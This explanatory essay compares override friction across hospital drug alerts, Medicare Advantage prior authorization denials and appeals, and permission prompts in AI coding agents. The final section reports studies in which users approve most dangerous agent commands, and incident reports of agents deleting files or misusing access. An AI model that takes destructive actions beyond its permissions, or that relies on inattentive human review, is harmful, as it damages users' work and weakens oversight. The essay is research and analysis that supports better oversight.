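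According to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*, software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston issued about 42,000 alerts in 2017 and 2018 about drugs for patients with kidney problems, and doctors overrode every one. Researchers judged 90.5% of the overrides of dose alerts appropriate. But they judged only 12.5% of the dose alerts themselves appropriate, so a doctor who dismissed every one unread would have had about the same share of appropriate overrides. The researchers found five cases of harm from the drugs, four of them after an inappropriate override.

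Heeding these alerts was also harder than overriding them. The software didn't calculate the patient's kidney function, adjust the dose or suggest another drug, so a doctor who took the alert seriously had to do all that herself. Making the alerts harder to override wouldn't have reduced this work, but having the software fill in the corrected dose would have removed much of it.

The results of these reviews also depend on what reviewers count as appropriate. Poly and colleagues report that the share of appropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95% across studies, partly because the alerts differed and probably also because the criteria did. Reviewers of the same overrides usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right. For example, they often accepted "will monitor" as a reason for an override,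 although Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed that the doctors knew of the danger or had checked on the patient.

Still, the overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate do seem to have been more dangerous. In a study of intensive care patients, Poly and colleagues report 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Only about 18% of overrides were inappropriate, but these rates imply that those overrides preceded more than half of the injuries. However, reviewers may have been more likely to call an override inappropriate if they could see from the chart that the patient was later harmed.

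### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame inappropriate overrides on alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop engaging with any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so that doctors dismiss correct alerts too. Users of AI agents may develop the same habit with permission prompts.

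Alert fatigue in hospitals is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. That review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a sign of it. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

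Ray and colleagues suggest that fatigue should raise override rates for all kinds of alert. But in the outpatient study with the allergy and kidney alerts, rates ranged from 24% for one kind of interaction alert to 85% for suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list, so doctors there were evidently not dismissing everything. They overrode 60% of ordinary drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that these doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, in which case explaining it more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts. Fatigue seems a more likely explanation at the Boston hospital, where doctors overrode everything, although the effort of heeding the alerts could also explain it.

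One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses compared with an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Hospitals would have to judge from the start whether doctors' responses were appropriate, including when they accepted an alert. Nobody has tested the measure yet.

A hospital can't reasonably infer fatigue from the number of alerts alone. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients and less time.

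### Showing fewer alerts

If most alerts are wrong, a hospital can remove the wrong ones instead of changing how hard alerts are to dismiss. The best evidence for this approach is a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024. The units switched, in random order, to software that showed only alerts for high-risk drug combinations, and the rate at which patients received such combinations fell by 12%. But four of the units had used no interaction alerts before, so part of the drop may have come from introducing alerts rather than from removing irrelevant ones. The trial mainly measured the combinations patients received, not the harm they suffered.

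Alerts can change prescriptions without measurably helping patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with about 43,000 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed their prescribing, but did not significantly reduce harm from the interactions. The harm estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit or a moderate increase in harm.

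Some hospitals use machine learning to choose which alerts to show. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from 2026, describes one such system, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes.

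The last figure is almost certainly a rate per alert. Suppose the old system produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed the order after 5% of them, or 500. The new one would produce 100 alerts, and doctors would change the order after 40% of them, which is eight times the rate but only 40 changes. Doctors would waste far less time on irrelevant alerts, but they would make 460 fewer changes, some of which might have prevented harm. But MedAware can catch errors that older systems miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid.

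Another approach is to train software on each doctor's past responses and hide the alerts she would probably override. This makes sense if her overrides are usually right. But in the outpatient study, doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, so software trained only on their responses would hide both kinds about equally, removing many useless allergy alerts but also many kidney alerts that the doctors should have heeded. So far, studies at single hospitals have shown only that such software is feasible.

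### Correcting the record once

Allergy alerts often recur because the patient's record is wrong. If a record lists a penicillin allergy that a patient doesn't have, every doctor who prescribes a related drug faces the same alert, and each override applies to only one order. Correcting the record would stop these alerts for good, but it takes more work than overriding an alert and mostly saves time for other doctors.

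*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, discusses software that could make it easier to correct mistaken allergy records. If a patient has taken amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, without a reaction, the software could suggest downgrading the recorded allergy. One prototype that combines notes on past reactions with information about each drug's ingredients was more accurate than conventional alerts, but its developers tested it on synthetic patients.

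Mistakes in the record would also last longer. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who developed a rash from the antibiotic vancomycin after a doctor overrode an allergy alert on the grounds that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If software had removed the allergy from the record for the same reason, the next doctor to prescribe vancomycin would not have seen an alert.

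## Insurance denials that few patients appeal

A doctor can dismiss most drug alerts in seconds, but a patient may need weeks to reverse an insurer's refusal to pay for care. About half of the people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, are in private Medicare Advantage plans. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some kinds of care, which means the plan must agree to pay before treatment begins. Plans increasingly use software, including AI, to help decide whether to approve requests.

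When a plan denies a request, the patient by default goes without the care or pays for it herself. She overrides the denial by appealing. Medicare's coverage rules determine what a plan must pay for, so denying care that meets them is misaligned. Plans have an incentive to deny such care because Medicare pays them a fixed amount per member, and they earn more if they pay for less treatment.

### What a patient has to do

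Plans took a median of about a day to decide ordinary requests in 2025, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Since January 2026 plans have had at most seven days to decide, or 72 hours if the request is urgent. Contesting the decision takes longer, and the route depends on whether the care has already begun.

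| Stage | The plan refuses care in advance | The plan stops covering care already under way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The patient or her doctor asks the plan to reconsider, within 65 days of the notice | The patient asks an independent review organisation for a fast decision, by noon on the day before coverage ends |
| 2 | If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer | The patient asks the same organisation to reconsider |
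| 3 | The patient asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge | The same |
| 4 | The patient goes to the Medicare Appeals Council | The same |

After the fourth stage, the patient can go to federal court. The plan has up to 30 days to decide the first stage of an ordinary appeal against a denial made before treatment, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient.

Asking for an appeal is fairly easy, but winning one usually takes medical records that address the plan's reason for refusing, and often a letter from the doctor explaining why the treatment is necessary. If the plan says the records are incomplete, someone, often at the doctor's office, has to work out what is missing and find it. Patients whose nursing-home coverage is ending have the least time. They may get only two days' notice, which leaves about a day to learn that they can appeal and make the call,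 while they are still recovering from a serious illness.

When a Medicare Advantage patient appeals a refusal to approve care in advance, the case moves to a second stage automatically unless the plan reverses its decision. Other kinds of US insurance lack this automatic review. KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that knowing an outsider will see an appeal next makes plans review it more carefully. The three markets also cover different patients and treatments, so the automatic review may explain only part of the gap.

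### Four million denials

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full national figures. Plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. Plans therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million were never appealed.

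Denial rates vary a lot between insurers. UnitedHealth, the largest, denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, though UnitedHealth also required approval less often. The range was wider for skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. Insurers denied 12% of these requests overall, but individual rates ran from 0.4% to 23%, according to a June 2026 inspector general's report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Denial rates can't show whether the strictest insurer is refusing care that patients need, the most lenient is paying for care that they don't, or their patients differ.

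### What the uncontested denials could hide

An overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose a plan issues 100 denials, patients appeal 12 of them, and 10 of the appeals succeed. If the reviewers are always right, 10 of the denials were wrong and two were right, but nobody has checked the other 88.

The plan would report the same appeal and overturn rates whether the 88 unappealed denials were all right or all wrong. If they were all right, 10% of the plan's denials were wrong, and patients got every one of those overturned. If they were all wrong, 98% of the denials were wrong, and patients got about a tenth of those overturned. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the right answer is known only for the denials that patients chose to contest.

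Narrowing the range from appeals alone requires an assumption about who appeals. If the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone the plan denied, about 83% of all denials would be wrong. If they appealed only when they had a strong case, the true share would be much lower. Testing either assumption requires reviewing denials that no one appealed.

### A random audit

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Excluding ineligible cases left 247, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. The reviewers concluded that 13%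 of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 17%. The actual sample was stratified, so its margin would differ somewhat, but this range is still far more useful than one of 10% to 98%.

In the example above, 13 of the 100 denials would be wrong. If the 10 denials overturned on appeal were among them, patients corrected 77% of the plan's errors, and only three of the 88 uncontested denials were wrong. The real percentage corrected in 2019 must have been lower, because patients appealed only 7.5% of denials that year. Even if every appeal had overturned a wrong denial, appeals would have corrected only 58% of the errors.

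ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, complained that the audit gave a misleading impression because plans had approved 95% of requests in 2018. The two figures are compatible. If plans deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about one request in 150. That is a low rate, but 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would be more than 500,000 wrongful denials.

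The rate may have changed since 2019. One common cause of the wrong denials was that plans applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Since 2024, plans have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative. The other common cause was that plans said the paperwork was insufficient when reviewers from the HHS Office of Inspector General thought it was enough. The 2024 requirement doesn't directly address that.

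### Why appeals and audits can disagree

An appeal often includes documents that the plan did not have when it denied the request. For example, a doctor might request a scan but forget to attach the notes showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The plan denies the request, then approves it on appeal after the doctor sends the notes. The appeal counts as a reversal, but an auditor who looked only at the original file would say the denial was correct.

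This can greatly change the correction rate, even if the number of denials, the appeals and the audit result stay the same. Suppose six of the 10 successful appeals in the example depended on new documents, so the auditors would have called only four of those denials wrong. The other nine wrong denials must then be among the 88 that nobody contested, and patients corrected 31% of the errors rather than 77%.

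An audit can also miss errors. If the physiotherapy notes never reach the file, the denial looks correct even though the patient qualifies for the scan. Plans may also reverse some correct denials because the treatment is cheap and they don't want to defend the decision before an independent reviewer. KFF also counts partial reversals, such as when a plan that first allowed 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions agrees to 12.

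An auditor could resolve much of this by judging whether each sampled denial was right on the documents the plan had, and whether it was still right after the auditor had asked the doctor for anything missing. The sample could include only uncontested denials, since appeals already give some information about the rest. A few hundred cases a year would be enough for a national estimate, but separate estimates for each insurer would require a few hundred from each. Planting known errors works for some systems, but it is hardly an option here because it would mean wrongly denying treatment to a real patient.

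### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients.

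The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of doctors' judgement and required employees to follow it under threat of dismissal. If that is true, the employees also faced override friction, far more than a doctor who has to telephone a pharmacist. UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Its subsidiary Optum has described the program as a care-support tool and said that physicians make the decisions, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

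The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. News stories often report this as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Even if the allegation is accurate, we can therefore learn almost nothing from it about the program's error rate. It would still be serious if UnitedHealth knew that nearly every appeal succeeded and kept denying care in the same way.

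The plaintiffs also allege that when patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued a new denial, so they had to keep appealing until they gave up, much as students in Delaware had to keep resetting their thermostats. UnitedHealth allegedly paid the few claims that reached the late stages, which kept them out of court. If so, those patients got their money without a court reviewing how UnitedHealth made its decisions.

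None of the plaintiffs had completed all four stages of appeal, which Medicare law normally requires before a lawsuit. In February 2025 the court excused them because completing the stages would have been futile if their allegations were true. It also dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it has not found that UnitedHealth denied anyone care because of nH Predict.

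In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defence is relevant because the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, as they explain in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

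The court has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, because the court later extended an earlier deadline and invited proposals for the rest. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists no judgment among the major filings up to 18 September 2026.

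### Publishing the figures

A 2024 federal regulation requires Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer to post prior authorization figures on their websites every year. The first set, covering 2025, was due by the end of March 2026. Insurers have to report the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage approved after appeal, and how long they took to decide.

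Insurers don't have to report how many people appealed. Without that number, nobody can work out how many denials went uncontested. An insurer that reports approving 0% after appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF also had trouble finding some of the figures, and never found CVS's figures for the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In July 2026, Medicare officials told insurers that a page doesn't count as public if people can't reach it by ordinary navigation.

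The overturn rate fell from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, but the actual drop may be smaller because KFF calculated the two figures differently. It had only percentages for 2025, so it weighted insurers by their number of members instead of their number of appeals. For example, two insurers might have the same number of members, but one overturns 90% of its 900 appealed denials and the other overturns 40% of its 100. Together they overturn 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser Permanente may have lowered the 2025 figure in this way, since it overturned only 40% of appealed denials that year and had very few appeals for its size the year before. The 2025 figures also leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

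A rule the government proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the underlying numbers, including how many requests they still refused after an appeal. A bill in Congress would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The national figures currently combine automated denials with human ones.

Massachusetts used more detailed data from insurers, broken down by type of service, to remove the need for some overrides. The state banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including physiotherapy and, for cancer patients, radiology, which had many requests and high approval rates.

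### AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Companies use AI and other software to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so they gain from denials much as private plans do. However, a clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request.

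The trial could lower spending even if the software also discourages treatment that patients need. Researchers could measure how much treatment fell by comparing the six states with others, but to learn whether patients needed that treatment, they would have to review the refused requests, including those that nobody contested. Traditional Medicare's earlier experience gives little guidance because the outcomes of appeals varied so much between services.

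| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment (2022) | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services (2022) | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, non-emergency ambulances (2022) | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser (2024) | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |

In KFF's figures, the rows with the fewest appeals do not tend to have the highest success rates, as they should if people always appealed their strongest cases first. But the services and insurers differ in so many ways that a real tendency to appeal stronger cases first could be hidden.

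### Who gives up

Some friction could be useful if it discourages people with weak claims. Suppose a treatment is worth $5,000 to a patient and an appeal takes $300 worth of effort. A patient with an 80% chance of winning stands to gain $4,000 on average and appeals, while one with a 5% chance stands to gain $250 and doesn't. But if the first patient is so ill or confused that appealing would take $4,500 worth of effort, she doesn't appeal either, despite her strong claim.

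National figures suggest that paperwork also deters some people with strong claims. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 of every 100 denials and won at least six of those appeals. In 2024, they appealed 11.5 and won about 9.3. If the denials in the two years were otherwise similar, between 1.8 and 3.3 of the four extra appeals succeeded, or 45% to 82%. Many people who would once have given up evidently had good cases, or could make them good by sending more documents. However, plans changed their practices over those five years, and the comparison doesn't show who filed the extra appeals.

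Research on welfare benefits has followed such people more closely, with mixed results. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients nearby fell by 16% but applications fell by only 10%, so the closures did not mainly deter people who would have been turned down anyway. The losses were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

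Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for food benefits but didn't receive them. Within nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about their eligibility and 18% of those also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled on their own. The friction had mostly held back people in less need, although they were probably just as entitled to the benefits.

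Insurance appeals are probably closer to disability claims, because the illness behind the claim also makes the paperwork harder. A direct test would be better than this analogy. Insurers or Medicare could offer help to a random half of the patients whose requests they deny, and compare how many in each half appeal and win.

AI software that writes appeal letters would be cheap to test. A chatbot can turn a denial notice and medical records into a letter in minutes. The share of denials that people appealed was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the spread of chatbots in those years did not noticeably raise it. But few patients may have thought to use one for this, and today's tools are much better. A letter-writing tool still can't help a patient who doesn't know she can appeal, and the doctor may have to supply the missing records. The tool would also make weak appeals easier to file.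 The effort of writing letters has been keeping out good claims if the extra appeals in a trial succeed about as often as ordinary ones, and mostly bad claims if nearly all of them fail.

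## Permission prompts in coding agents

Refusing a coding agent's next action takes one keystroke, which is far less work than appealing an insurance denial. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by acting on a person's computer. Its user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, using each result to decide what to do next. It can take hundreds of steps in one session, and a bad step can delete files or leak passwords.

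Many agents show a permission prompt before a risky action and wait for the user to approve or refuse it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. The evidence so far suggests that users miss most bad actions at these prompts, even though refusing takes little effort. If so, the effort of refusing is probably not the main reason wrong defaults stay in place.

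### Three ways to say yes and one to say no

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a fairly typical permission prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt appears when the agent tries to run a project's tests. It shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command. The user can choose "No" or one of three kinds of "Yes". The first approves only this command, and the second also stops prompts for similar commands. The third switches to automated review, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions.

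"Yes" and "No" take the same effort to select, but "No" can lead to more work. If the user gives no reason, the agent stops, and she has to tell it what to do instead. If she types a reason, the agent takes it into account and carries on.

An approval can also last longer than a refusal. The option to stop asking about a command usually applies to every later session on the same project. The prompt has no option to refuse a kind of command permanently, so a user who wants that has to open a separate menu and write a rule.

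It makes sense to treat the action proposed in a permission prompt as the default and a refusal as the override, because the agent would carry out the action if it didn't have to ask. Strictly speaking, though, the prompt is more like a form on which employees must choose whether to save than like automatic enrolment, because nothing happens until the user answers.

### Users approve 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

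Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% earlier in the year, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. As with doctors' override rates, these figures alone aren't evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions are probably harmless. The rise is also hard to interpret, since users may have become less attentive or agents may have proposed fewer bad actions.

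Users are much more critical of plans, which Claude Code can write before it changes anything. They reject 39% of them. Rejecting a plan takes at least as much effort as refusing a command, because the user has to explain what to change. Users are evidently willing to do this when they see something they don't like.

But plans also give people more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, while there is seldom much to dispute about running the tests. The comparison is good evidence that effort doesn't stop people from saying no, but it can't show how many bad commands they approve.

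### One dangerous command per session

To measure that, Anthropic used a seeded error, a known but harmless mistake that researchers plant to see whether people catch it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

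Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 15.7%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts.

This drop fits approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue among doctors. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work.

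The 13.6% figure may not apply to people working on their own projects. Developers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a prompt than paid testers, who may also have assumed that a study wouldn't ask them to run anything harmful. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The rate also depends on how obvious the danger was, and Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing prompts with automated review as the default. Still, the true rate would have to be nearly four times as high for users to catch half of such commands.

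### What automated review caught

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through its automated review, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the review allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
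| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both testers and automated review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than automated review did alone. Testers refused about 5% of the commands that automated review missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. A tired human reviewer therefore adds little protection beyond automated review, at least if she still has to answer all the routine prompts.

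The comparison doesn't include safe commands, so it can't show how often automated review would have blocked harmless ones. It also measures automated review against typical users rather than careful ones. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose automated review may do different work. The flagging could also distort the figures. If an attempt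 that automated review blocks is enough to get a session flagged, the flagged sessions with automated review will include many in which nothing bad happened.

Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in the change, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he pointed out that automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

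### The same button with more information

If people approve bad actions because they don't understand them, better information should help even when refusing takes as much effort as before. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke one of the user's instructions.

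In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. To spot the problem, the user has to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different display.

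| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

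People refused far more unsafe actions with the fullest display than with the short description. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised them and might have made no difference, since the estimate of its own effect was uncertain. Mistaken overrides also seem to have increased, though by much less.

This was a small exploratory study with unpaid volunteers who weren't writing software. They also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, because half of what they saw was bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry approved or refused 18 everyday actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these on average. Both results are far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, where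 only one prompt in a session was dangerous. The studies differ too much to show whether this was because the prompts were clearer, the sessions shorter or the bad actions more common.

The information also took time to read, with the fullest display adding about 17 seconds to each decision, or 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Few developers would accept that delay for routine commands. As with overdraft protection, deciding whether to refuse can take far longer than refusing.

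### Commands that do not show their effects

Even a user who reads a coding agent's whole permission prompt may not learn what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, collected between February 2024 and March 2026. It points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Other requests show all the code, but in one long line that few people could check at a glance.

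Zhong and colleagues identified problems with the user's review as one of the causes in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, so nobody looked at the action before it ran. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. Some reports fell into both groups. The AI model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software were a factor in 218.

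Users were much better at recognising damage once it had happened, and evidently found a missing folder easier to recognise than a command that would delete it. In the reports that included when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. The real share is probably lower, because people who never noticed the damage couldn't report it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 40% of the harm was permanent, so users often noticed too late to undo it. Public reports also leave out the bad actions that users stopped in time, so they can't show how well prompts work overall.

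### Careful with code but not with commands

Developers who approve an agent's actions without close review aren't necessarily careless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Checking code usually takes far more effort than pressing "No", so many developers who skipped close review at the prompts were still putting effort into checking the code.

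Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents probably didn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. General warnings about risky agents are unlikely to solve the problem, because a developer who knows that agents sometimes delete things may still not see that a particular command will do so.

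Inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, was the only habit associated with closer review of several kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs give developers something concrete to check before they approve an action.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

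People who say they read prompts carefully may be overestimating how carefully they read. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous prompt carefully and understood it, far more than 13.6% should have refused. But the survey answers could also be true if people read the words without understanding what the command would do. More than three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at riskier requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which works only if they can tell from the prompt which requests those are.

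### Turning the prompts off

A user who approves nearly everything soon has a reason to stop the prompts. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Wang and colleagues note that a single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of prompts. The effort of approving good actions, rather than of refusing bad ones, therefore drives people away from the prompts.

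By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. At some point, 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

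According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience. The rise could be a sensible response to an agent that has proved reliable, or it could be fatigue. The usage data would look the same in either case. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Similarly, software trained on doctors' overrides might hide alerts they should heed.

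These shortcuts also affect how to interpret the 97% approval rate. Users who have exempted the commands they consider routine should refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts, because those prompts are more worth reading. The approval rate is high even though many users have already exempted some commands.

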